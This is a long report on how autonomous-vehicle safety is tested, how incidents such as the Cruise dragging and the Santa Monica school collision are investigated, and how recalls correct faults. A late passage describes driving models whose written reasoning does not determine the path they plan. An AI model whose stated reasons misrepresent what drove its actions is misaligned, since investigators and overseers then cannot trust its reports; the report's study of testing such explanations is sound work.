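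*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, applied this kind of reasoning to deaths. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the study's figure for human drivers as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would have needed more than 12 years to cover the distance. Doing so without a death would show only that the cars were probably no deadlier than human drivers. To show that they caused at most half as many deaths per mile, the fleet would need 550 million miles without one.

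Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries. Waymo has since driven about the distance they said was needed, but mostly with paying customers. It counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026.

The rule of three no longer applies to deaths involving Waymo cars, because at least one has occurred. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. With exactly one death, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, the solution of e^(−x)(1 + x) = 0.05, and the distance needed rises to 435 million miles. The Waymo car may have done nothing wrong, but the death still counts because the human figure also includes deaths regardless of fault. Waymo says it has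 not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths.

Tesla's robotaxis need to drive much further before we can judge much about their death rate. In December 2026 the company announced that they had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that this total may include supervised driving. Even if every mile had been driverless and free of deaths, the upper bound on the death rate would be 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate.

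Non-fatal faults can be far more common, so they take less driving to detect. In October 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week, and Waymo has since reported more than four million. The table shows how long a fleet of each size would have to drive without a failure.

| What the company wants to show, with 95% confidence | Clean miles | Weeks at 2 million miles a week | Weeks at 4 million |
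|---|---|---|---|
| A fault occurs less than once in a million miles | 3 million | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| A fault occurs less than once in 10 million miles | 30 million | 15 | 7.5 |
| Deaths are no more frequent than with human drivers | 275 million | 138 | 69 |

The software that Waymo recalled over school buses was current for only 11 weeks, and most of the fleet ran it for about seven. At the rate its fleet was driving then, Waymo could not have driven 30 million miles on that release before replacing it. The larger fleet of 2026 could do so in half the time the earlier fleet would have needed, but a fault that occurs once in 10 million miles would also happen twice as often, about every two and a half weeks.

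These calculations treat miles as independent, but cars with identical software do not fail independently. When one car misreads a scene, others that meet the same scene are likely to misread it too. For example, on 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). A clean record on the same few streets is therefore weaker evidence than a clean record over the same number of miles on varied streets.

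The calculation also assumes that someone notices every failure, and that miles are a sensible measure of exposure. A car that drives a million miles at night may never meet a school bus, so counting encounters makes more sense for this fault. To show that a car passes fewer than one stopped bus in 10,000, a company needs 30,000 encounters without a failure. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. At 5,000 a week, reaching 30,000 would take six weeks. On a closed track with a hired bus and 100 trials a day, it would take 300 days.

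### How far evidence carries over to new software

The most important assumption in Kalra and Paddock's argument is that the system stays the same. Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability specialist quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), says the argument assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Companies break this assumption whenever they update the system, enter a new city or start driving on motorways.

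If no evidence carried over from one release to the next, each release would start from zero miles, and no company could support a claim about rare faults. But if all of it carried over, Waymo could cite its whole history for software it installed yesterday, and the school bus recall shows why that would be unsafe. Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025. Suppose the rule about priority vehicles had been in the software for all those miles and had never caused a car to pass a school bus. The rule of three would then have set an upper limit of one such fault every 33 million miles. After the August release, according to the recall filing published by NHTSA, Waymo received 12 citations in about seven weeks, or roughly one every 1.2 million miles.

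Engineers can defend a middle position by rerunning old scenarios on the new software and looking for unintended changes. This is more convincing when they have changed one isolated rule than when they have retrained a network, because retraining can alter behaviour in scenes unrelated to the reason for the update. Waymo pools all its releases when it compares its crash rates with those of human drivers, because dividing the miles would leave too few crashes for each version. It approves individual releases using a separate set of tests with acceptance criteria, and passengers on the first day of a new release depend much more on those tests than on the pooled record.

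### Searching for faults in simulation

In simulation, a company can repeat a dangerous scene thousands of times without endangering anyone. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is good evidence that it avoids the mistakes that kill people in human-driven cars. But because the scenes come from human crashes, they would leave out situations that people handle easily and the software does not.

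A simulator also contains assumptions about how other road users behave. The model that Cornelisse and colleagues trained by self-play collided far more often among recorded human drivers than among copies of itself, so testing it only with copies would have missed most of the problem. Even a test made from real recordings can be too easy. In Löwens and colleagues' experiment, a planner scored almost as well when it could not see traffic as it did with cameras.

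The mix of test scenes can change the result even if the software stays the same. Wiesbrock (2026) gives the example of a network that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs reports an accuracy of 94%, while one who reverses the numbers reports 86%. With cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany, the figure is 90.7%. Too many easy scenes in a driving test distort the result in the same way, so Wiesbrock argues that tests of learned systems must both cover all the important scenes and include scenes in proportion to how often they occur.

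Tests that include scenes strictly in proportion to how often they occur on the road contain very few rare scenes, which is often where the faults are. Scenario generation addresses this by using a program to vary features such as a pedestrian's speed, the position of a parked van and the brightness of the sun, and to search for combinations that make the car fail. The program may find in an hour a combination that a fleet would meet once in several years. Testers can then weight each result by how common the scene is to estimate the failure rate on the road, although the weights for very rare combinations are partly guesses.

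A program that generates simulated tests can only vary the features someone has included. If it has 50 settings for pedestrians but none for temporary road signs, it will not find a fault that depends on those signs. Marron and colleagues advise developers to look for parts of a simulation that seem too simple, such as pedestrians who all behave alike. They also suggest imagining the car somewhere harder to drive than the place it is designed for. For a car meant for a quiet suburb, this might be a narrow alley in a medieval town full of tourists. Developers can then check whether any problem they imagine there could also happen in the suburb.

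In a perturbation test, the tester changes one detail of a scene and checks whether the car's behaviour changes as it should. This partly avoids the semantic gap, because nobody has to specify the ideal path. For example, if the tester moves a construction site out of the car's lane, the car should stop swerving round it. Gerstenecker and colleagues exposed the shortcuts in PlanT 2.0 this way. The method can reveal a weakness, but not how often it matters in traffic. Testers also have to think of the right detail to change, and few would have thought of removing the cones while leaving the warning sign.

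### Silent trials and staged release

In a silent trial, often called shadow mode, the new software runs in a car driven by the old software or a human. It receives real sensor data and plans a path, but it doesn't control the car. Engineers look at the moments when its plan differs from what the car did. This tests the software on real streets, with real weather and people, at almost no risk, and no one has to invent the scenes.

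A silent trial might have exposed the school bus fault, since the new software would have planned to drive off while the old software kept the car waiting, but someone would have had to spot the difference. If two versions differed noticeably once every 10 miles, two million miles would produce 200,000 differences, most of them harmless or improvements. Engineers need a filter to pick out the important ones, and a filter for likely collisions would miss a car that passes a bus without coming close to anyone.

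Silent trials also miss faults that depend on the new software's own actions. PlanT 2.0 braked early, which caused a parked car to pull out late, and the model then hit it. If another program had been driving at normal speed while PlanT 2.0 only planned, the parked car would have pulled out at the usual time and the test would have missed the fault.

Staged release fills this gap by letting the new software drive, at first in only part of the fleet or one city. If something goes wrong, fewer people are exposed, and engineers can compare the updated cars with the others on the same days. But a small part of the fleet drives few miles.

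Waymo's August release seems to have followed this pattern, since most of the fleet did not get it until about four weeks later. Waymo has not published how many cars had it in between. If a tenth of the fleet had it for those four weeks and drove 800,000 miles in total, the chance of at least one police citation before most cars had the release would have been about 49%, at the later rate of one citation per 1.2 million miles. Raising the chance to 95% would have meant keeping the release at that stage for about 18 weeks. Cars probably passed more buses than the police recorded, so a company that checked its own recordings for passes could have needed less time.

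A release limited to some cities can also miss hazards elsewhere. In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on Phoenix freeways six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken steps to improve how its cars responded to closures. In May, its cars in the Bay Area entered construction zones in a different way, by driving between the cones that closed off a neighbouring lane.

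### What crash comparisons miss

Two recent studies compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. Waymo's own study covers five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million driverless miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024. The IIHS is an American research group funded by insurers. Both studies leave out freeways.

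| Study and type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Waymo: serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues: any injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues: any crash a person would report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The studies use different methods to make robotaxi and human crash rates comparable. Robotaxi companies have had to report even trivial contact, while people often don't report crashes at all. Waymo increased the human figure for injury crashes to allow for unreported ones, and adjusted the human rates for the areas where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues instead read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and kept the 22% for which they judged a reasonable person would have called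 the police. The injury rates for both robotaxis and humans are more than twice as high in Waymo's study, but the percentage difference between them is almost the same in both studies. This agreement is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the human drivers around them.

Some of Waymo's advantage comes from empty cars, since a crash with fewer people is less likely to injure anyone. Almost half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside, and *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half the company's miles in California carry no passenger. But empty cars explain only part of the difference, because crashes in which an airbag inflates are also 82% less frequent for Waymo, and its airbags inflate whether or not the car is occupied.

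Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports another criticism, that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average human-driven car mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re, that also compared its cars with recent human-driven ones. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than the recent cars and 92% fewer than human-driven cars in general. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference, although Waymo took part in the study.

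A low overall crash rate does not rule out a particular fault. Waymo's figures imply about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. If a hidden fault had caused one additional injury crash every 10 million miles, it would have added 27 over the whole period, and the reduction would have been just under 80% instead of 82%. A count of 183 can vary by 27 through chance alone, so nobody could have detected the fault from the total.

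Many faults do not affect crash totals. Waymo knew of no collisions from the school bus fault, and *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* found no Phoenix crashes related to freeway construction in the federal records. Yet NHTSA lists 3,871 vehicles in the construction-zone recall, and a car travelling at speed among road workers is dangerous. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations that play down edge cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. The recalls support his point about what the totals leave out, though they do not show that the totals are wrong.

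Dividing the crashes into smaller groups can help, but the numbers soon become too small. In Teoh and colleagues' study, Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists. The estimated rate was 19% higher than for human drivers, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 62% lower to 269% higher. Waymo's own study covered more than five times the miles and found nine cyclist crashes with injuries, compared with 65 expected. Even that study would have almost no data on cyclists at night in one city.

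Teoh and colleagues also warn that a fleet is not "safe" just because its crash rate is lower than that of human drivers, since the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Other companies' crash rates are unknown, because only Waymo publishes the miles needed to calculate them. IIHS's president, David Harkey, says in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

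### Nobody tests human drivers for everything either

A new driver usually gets a licence after a short test on ordinary roads, which doesn't check how they would respond to a tsunami. Jonathan Adkins heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road safety offices. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he argues that people have expected autonomous vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. In Smart Cities Dive, he says regulators should judge the technology by data from millions of miles, not by one viral video or isolated incident.

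Requiring proof that a car has no faults would hold it to a standard no human driver could meet. Introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could also prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones, according to RAND modelling of different release dates, which Waymo cites.

An examiner can learn more from a short driving test about a person than about software. Someone who can drive across town has also spent years learning what children, roadworks and floods are, and the examiner can rely on that knowledge without testing it. A learned model may pass the same test using shortcuts. PlanT 2.0, for example, drove well until someone moved a few cones. A mistake in software can also affect many more cars. Waymo's misjudgement about school buses was in the software of 3,067 cars, whereas a person who misunderstands the rule affects only the car they are driving.

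Cars can keep mishandling a rare situation, or one that usually ends without contact, for a long time without affecting their crash rate. Waymo argues that hard situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, occur regularly at its scale, and that its crash rate would be much higher if its cars could not handle them. This argument is persuasive for situations that are common and often end in a crash.

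## After an incident, how can anyone tell where the behaviour came from?

Crash rates can show that a fleet crashes less often than human drivers, but not why one car behaved as it did. To find that out, investigators need the car's recordings, its software and the company's documents. They also need a standard to judge the car by, because a crash doesn't prove that the car drove badly.

### Whether the car did anything wrong

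NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a crash near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was driving away from the school after dropping off a passenger. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last of five cars queueing at a stop sign and hurried across the street between that car and a large SUV in front of it. The Waymo car, coming the other way at 17 miles per hour, braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. The speed limit there was 25 miles per hour, but a 15-mile-per-hour zone ended only about 40 feet before the crash site.

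According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, and slowed to under 6 miles per hour before hitting her. In Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. Impact energy grows with the square of the speed, so the car hit her with less than a fifth of the energy of the modelled collision.

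Engineers call such a model a reference driver. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) introduced one called NIEON, which represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. The Santa Monica figure probably comes from this model or a similar one. Engineers put the modelled driver in the reconstructed scene, at the real car's position and speed. Once the danger becomes visible, the modelled driver takes as long to respond as a human would, then brakes or steers.

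The result depends heavily on the assumed response time. Suppose the Waymo car and the modelled human both brake at 0.8 g, which is hard braking on a dry road. The car travels 3.2 metres while slowing from 17 to 6 miles per hour, and the human travels 1.2 metres while slowing from 17 to 14. The human therefore starts braking 2 metres later, which at 17 miles per hour is a delay of only 0.27 seconds. If the human had responded 0.1 seconds sooner, the impact speed would have been just under 12 miles per hour instead of 14.

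The comparison also leaves out how fast a careful person would have been driving. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) separates avoiding a conflict from responding well once one has begun, and uses NIEON to measure only the response. Assuming the same braking and a one-second response time, a human driving at 10 miles per hour when the girl appeared at the same distance would have stopped about 3 metres short of her.

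NHTSA focused on this earlier stage in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), asking whether the car had shown "appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. The agency also planned to examine the system's "intended behavior" in and around school zones. Waymo's figure doesn't settle either question, because a car can be going too fast for the street even if it then responds faster than any human.

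Some facts also favour Waymo. Its car was travelling 8 miles per hour below the limit, and according to SMDP's *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*, police said the girl had crossed outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard. But a careful driver near a school expects some children to cross that way.

In June 2026 Waymo (2026) presented a newer model, ReD (Reference Driver), as a benchmark for a "careful, competent human driver". *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) reports that ReD covers the run-up to a crash as well as the last-second reactions covered by Waymo's older models.

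In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) model a driver who judges another vehicle's distance and speed from how large it looks and how quickly it seems to grow, and who cannot detect very slow growth. The model generates several paths the other vehicle might take, favouring those that follow the rules of the road. When events differ from what the driver expected, a measure of surprise builds up. Once it reaches a threshold, the driver chooses a new plan, weighing the risk of a collision against harsh braking, leaving the lane and losing speed.

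In one simulation, the modelled driver took 1.4 seconds to respond when a vehicle ahead braked suddenly. It took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 to reach the threshold and 0.2 to move between pedals. The model also reproduced human failures. When an oncoming vehicle steered straight towards the driver, the model crashed in 82% of runs, and most people in a driving simulator also crashed.

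But Schumann and colleagues tested the model in only three situations, all involving other vehicles, not pedestrians. In the test with the braking vehicle, they also set the driver's preferred speed to the driver's starting speed. The tests therefore don't show that the model can predict how slowly a careful person would drive past a school.

NHTSA could learn more from what Waymo intended the car to do. If Waymo had specified a speed for streets just outside a school zone, NHTSA could judge that choice. Otherwise, how cautiously the car drove there depended on what it had learned. NHTSA asked Waymo how it maps school zones, how it sets speeds in them and how its cars recognise groups of children, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. Both federal investigations were still open in June 2026, and neither agency appears to have published a finding since.

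### Securing the recordings

An investigator first needs to secure the raw sensor data, the log of what the software detected, predicted and planned, the versions of the software and map, and any messages to or from remote staff. NHTSA asked Waymo for nearly all of these in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which concerns the school buses. Waymo had to supply video of each incident, synchronised with the car's planned paths and its predictions of what others would do. If it didn't answer fully, it risked a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million.

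Ordinary event data recorders save only data such as speed and braking for a few seconds around a crash. This can show that a car braked late, but not whether its software had detected a pedestrian. California's vehicle code requires autonomous vehicles to have a separate device that saves sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years.

A rule that ties recording to a collision misses incidents without one, such as a car passing a school bus. It may also miss what happens after the impact, which matters if the car moves again. NHTSA therefore asks for video until the car has come to its final stop. For incidents without a collision, it asks for at least 30 seconds of video before and after the possible violation.

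Recordings can also correct early accounts. When NHTSA opened its Santa Monica investigation, it wrote that the girl had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB later used video from the car and a school surveillance camera to describe the SUV as part of the queue at the stop sign. The difference affects how predictable it was that a child would run out, because children often get out of cars queueing beside a school.

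Even a complete recording shows only what the sensors picked up and what the engineers chose to log. If the software discarded a faint detection of a pedestrian without logging it, the raw data may still show her, but the log won't show why the car didn't respond to her.

### Reconstructing what the car perceived

On 2 October 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit a woman in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their findings into one timeline.

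The Cruise car and a Nissan driven by a person were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, the woman began to cross on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path, and the Nissan's driver fled.

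| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She entered the crosswalk while the car was moving at 5.5 mph | It soon predicted that she would leave the lane in time, and kept accelerating |
| −4.8 | She was in the Nissan's lane, with the Nissan approaching | It predicted paths that could cross, but did not consider a collision between the two |
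| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph | It kept the car at about 17.6 mph, though a camera had captured the collision |
| −2.0 | The Nissan was still pushing her along | It lost track of her, and afterwards recognised her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She entered the car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead | It did not brake |
| −0.25 | The car was moving at 19.1 mph | It detected something in the way and sent commands to brake and steer |
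| 0 | The front bumper hit her at 18.6 mph | It classified the collision as a side impact |
| 1.8 | The car had run over her and stopped | About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over |
| 5.8 | A wheel was slipping against her legs | It detected the slip and began to slow the car down |
| 8.8 | The car stopped for good, with her under it | It had not recognised that she was there |

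According to Exponent's report, cited in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the software misjudged where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was. Koopman adds that the car's own body blocked much of the lidar's view of her at the moment of impact. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify them.

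The car then pulled over, as it was designed to. Cruise's cars did this after some collisions to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of another crash. Pulling over makes sense after a scrape along the side, because a car left in a traffic lane is a hazard, but here a woman was trapped underneath, and the movement made her injuries much worse. Exponent found no failed hardware or software, so the crash resembles the hazards that ISO 21448 covers.

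A timeline like this can show that one event came before another, but it doesn't prove that the first caused the second. The misclassified impact came just before the pull-over, but so did the car's mistake about its own position. To find out which mattered, engineers have to change one and see whether the car still pulls over.

### Replaying the scene and changing one factor

In a replay, engineers feed the recorded sensor data into the same version of the software and check whether it makes the same decisions. If it does, they can repeat the scene as often as they like. If it doesn't, the cause may have been something missing from the recording, such as a delayed message between two computers or a chip that slowed down in the heat.

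A simple replay becomes unreliable once the software acts differently than it did on the original drive. If the car brakes earlier, its cameras would see the street from positions that the original drive didn't record. Engineers then need a simulator to generate the missing data and predict how other people would have reacted. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, 2026) describes a virtual test platform that Waymo calibrated with data from years of development. The calibration makes the simulated streets and cars more believable, but nobody can know what a particular pedestrian would have done.

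Engineers can sometimes answer a counterfactual question, a question about what would have happened under different circumstances, with a short calculation. Exponent found that the Cruise car would have missed the woman if it had started braking when she entered its lane. It was then travelling at 18.4 miles per hour, or 8.2 metres per second, and she was 6.6 metres away. At a deceleration of 0.8 g, the stopping distance is:

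8.2² / (2 × 7.8) ≈ 4.3 metres

That leaves 2.3 metres, which the car would have covered in about 0.28 seconds. A computer might detect a person and apply the brakes in that time, but a human driver could not.

The same result can therefore count for or against the car, depending on the standard. Koopman criticises Exponent for switching between standards, sometimes comparing the car with a human and sometimes excusing it for the limits of its software. Exponent acknowledges that a human driver who reacted too slowly to avoid the impact would probably still have stopped and checked before driving on.

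The choice of factor to change also matters. Quinn Emanuel wrote that the accident would not have happened "but for" the Nissan's driver, which Koopman calls narrowly true. But the woman would also have escaped the dragging if the Cruise car had waited for its remote staff, who connected within five seconds and saw it already pulling over. And the car might not have hit her if it had slowed while she crossed its lane, instead of speeding up by 8 miles per hour. A counterfactual test can identify all of these as causes, but it doesn't show which one a company should have prevented.

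The "but for" test can also miss a cause. Suppose either the misclassified impact or the mapping error would have been enough to make the car pull over. The car would still have moved if only one had been corrected, so neither error would pass the test as a cause. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a formal definition of causation that handles such cases. Roughly, an investigator can hold some of the other circumstances fixed, even at values they did not have, and check whether changing one factor changes the outcome. With the mapping error removed, correcting the impact classification would keep the car still, so the misclassification counts as a cause. NHTSA does not require this method, but it asks companies for both "causal and contributing factors", which at least discourages them from stopping at the first error they find.

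### Comparing versions and looking for a decision

Engineers can also run a recorded scene through earlier software releases. If a car waits under one release and drives off under the next, the update probably introduced the behaviour. Waymo linked its school bus fault to a particular release because its cars passed buses more often after it was installed. But a release can contain many changes, so engineers need to undo them one at a time to find the cause. A behaviour may also become more frequent because traffic has changed. For example, cars encounter many more school buses in the first month after a late-summer release than they did in July.

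To tell whether anyone wanted a behaviour, investigators look for a requirement, a setting or a decision from before the incident, because finding the change that caused the behaviour doesn't show intent. NHTSA asks for the date of each relevant design change and the reason for it, as well as test results and other documents, including drafts.

The pull-over after the San Francisco crash was intended, since Cruise had designed its cars to do it, but the dragging was not. The decision to move off without waiting for a person is harder to classify. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have been under pressure because its stranded cars had blocked traffic and drawn heavy criticism. Cruise tolerated the risk if engineers had warned that somebody might be trapped under a car and managers had approved the immediate pull-over anyway, but it was unintended if nobody had considered the possibility. Both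 published reviews excluded safety engineering from their scope, so they don't settle this.

The car's acceleration towards the woman raises a similar question. A learned model had predicted that she would be out of the way, and she did leave the lane in time. But California law requires drivers to slow down or take other action needed to protect a pedestrian in a crosswalk. An internal document with a rule that let the car accelerate whenever the prediction was confident enough would be evidence of intent, though the lack of such a document would prove little.

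### Who controls the evidence

Within seconds, Cruise's remote staff in Arizona saw the woman on the car's bonnet and the car starting to pull over. By 3:45 the next morning, someone had written in the company's crisis channel that the car had moved with her underneath it. Koopman reports that more than 100 people at Cruise, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging by the time it was briefing regulators and the media.

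The accounts Cruise gave outsiders differed:

| Audience | What Cruise provided |
|---|---|
| San Francisco officials, 3 October | The full video, with a discussion of the dragging |
| California DMV, 3 October | A meeting in which, according to the DMV, Cruise did not disclose the dragging |
| NHTSA, 3 October | The full video, but no discussion of the dragging in the meeting |
| Journalists, 3 October | A video that ended at the moment of impact |
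| NHTSA, first two written reports | No mention of the dragging |

Cruise said that it had tried to send regulators a full 45-second video but that internet problems had cut it short, according to Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024). A poor connection could explain an interrupted video, but not why nobody mentioned the dragging aloud or in the written reports. Cruise's deputy general counsel and communications director had both approved a draft account that omitted the dragging.

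The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise first included the dragging in its third report to NHTSA, on 2 November. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) records that the chief executive resigned and that Cruise dismissed nine executives and later laid off 24% of its staff. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to the US Department of Justice that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business the following month.

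Even the public evidence about Cruise's failures comes largely from reviews that Cruise paid for. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that its report leaves out General Motors' internal discussions. Exponent's published report is heavily redacted in places. The reviews still contain a lot that damaged Cruise, and those parts are more believable because Cruise paid for the reviews. Outsiders also had some influence, since a judge at California's utilities regulator, which licenses paid rides, had ordered Cruise to submit Quinn Emanuel's report, according to a filing by Cruise.

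When a company holds nearly all the recordings, a regulator may not know what to ask for. The DMV could have asked for video of the dragging only if it had known or suspected that the car had moved again. A fixed rule about what companies must hand over, including everything up to the car's final stop, avoids this problem. Independent recordings, like the school camera's video in Santa Monica, help investigators check whether the company's material is complete.

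### Why end-to-end systems are harder to trace

Exponent could tell that Cruise's software had mistaken a frontal impact for a side impact because the software output that classification separately. An end-to-end network may output only a path. Its internal numbers may contain an equivalent of "side impact", but no engineer defined it, and it may be spread over thousands of numbers that also represent other things.

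Engineers can train a small additional program, called a probe, to detect from these numbers whether the network has registered, say, a pedestrian. A probe can show that the information is present, but not that it affected the path. In one case, for example, TransFuser's map was fairly accurate but its path was wrong.

Replay and counterfactual tests still work because they use only the network's inputs and outputs. Engineers can erase a pedestrian from the recording and see whether the planned path changes. Researchers exposed PlanT 2.0's shortcuts in a similar way, by moving construction cones. But an edited image may contain blurred patches unlike anything in training, and the network may be reacting to those instead of to the pedestrian's absence.

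Comparing versions is also harder, because retraining can change every number in the network. If engineers suspect that certain recordings caused the behaviour, the most direct test is to retrain the network without them. This is expensive for a large model, and it may take several runs, because two networks trained on the same data can behave differently by chance.

### Whether a model's explanation can be trusted

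Some newer driving models generate written reasoning, such as "slowing for the cyclist ahead", before they produce a path. If this text reliably described what determined the path, investigators could use it as they use the logs of older systems.

Experiments suggest that a driving model's written reasoning often doesn't determine the path it plans. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), Song and colleagues trained models to write reasoning and then plan a path, and tested what the plans depended on. Removing the written reasoning made little difference to the planning scores, while removing information about the car's own motion and route lowered them sharply. Song and colleagues propose that the reasoning is a by-product of training rather than a step that determines the path. The test of models' answers about causes, cited in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, supports the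 same conclusion.

Developers can train a model so that its words and actions agree more often. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA researchers reported that reinforcement learning improved this consistency by 37% in their driving model. Such training makes a car less likely to write "stopping" and then drive on. But an explanation can match an action and still give the wrong reason for it. A model that keeps braking because the car is already braking could write "slowing for the red light" at every red light, and its words would match its actions.

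Investigators can test the model's written explanation in two ways. They can change the text, for example from "red light ahead" to "green light ahead", and see whether the path changes. If it doesn't, the model probably did not use that text to plan the path. They can also leave the text alone and edit the recording so that the light is green. If the car still slows down in the same way, the red light was probably not why it slowed.

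## How is unintended behaviour corrected, and do the corrections hold?

Once engineers have traced a behaviour, they can change the software, limit where the cars drive or take them off the road. In the United States, the usual legal procedure for correcting a dangerous behaviour is the safety recall. Waymo filed at least four in 2026. One, in November, concerned cars that had entered closed freeway lanes. They had done so after a June recall for much the same behaviour.

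### How a software recall works

A company may learn of a fault from its own driving records, a police citation, a complaint or the news. At Waymo, a Field Safety Committee reviews incidents and can restrict the cars immediately, while a more senior Safety Board decides whether to recall. NHTSA can investigate and order a recall, but manufacturers usually decide to recall vehicles themselves. They then have five working days to file a report that covers the number of vehicles involved, the defect, the danger, the events that led to the decision and the remedy.

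US law treats behaviour as a safety defect if it creates an unreasonable risk, whether or not anyone chose it. Tesla's rolling stop had its own setting and Waymo's school bus fault surprised its engineers, but both companies filed the same recall form. Waymo left the form's section on cause blank in its 2026 filings on floods and construction zones. A recall can therefore go ahead without anyone outside the company knowing whether the behaviour was intended.

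Waymo owns its whole fleet and updates it over the air, sometimes long before it files a recall report. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which Waymo submitted in May 2025 after minor crashes with obstacles in the road, covers software older than a release of 7 November 2024. Waymo had corrected the fault six months before the recall put it on public record.

In its reply to Waymo's flood filing, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told the company that the filing lacked a final remedy and that it had to submit an amended filing. The agency also reminded Waymo that it must send eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones. Such reports mainly track how many vehicles the manufacturer has repaired, which is useful when owners have to bring their cars to a dealer. Waymo can update its fleet within weeks, so its count soon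 reaches 100% whether or not the update works.

NHTSA does not approve a remedy before the company installs it. If the agency later suspects that the remedy has failed, it can open a recall query, as it did in the school bus case almost a year after Waymo's update.

### What a company can change

| Correction | What changes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted patch | The code or setting that produced the fault | Another cause produces the same behaviour |
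| Retraining | The learned model, using new examples or a new reward | The model misses variations of the scene, or gets worse at scenes it used to handle |
| Rule-based guard | The commands that a learned model may carry out | The car has not detected what the rule is about, or stops when it should not |
| Narrower operational design domain | Where and when the cars drive | The hazard appears where the map or forecast showed none |
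| Suspension | Whether the cars drive at all | Cars already on the road get stuck, and the fault returns with the service |

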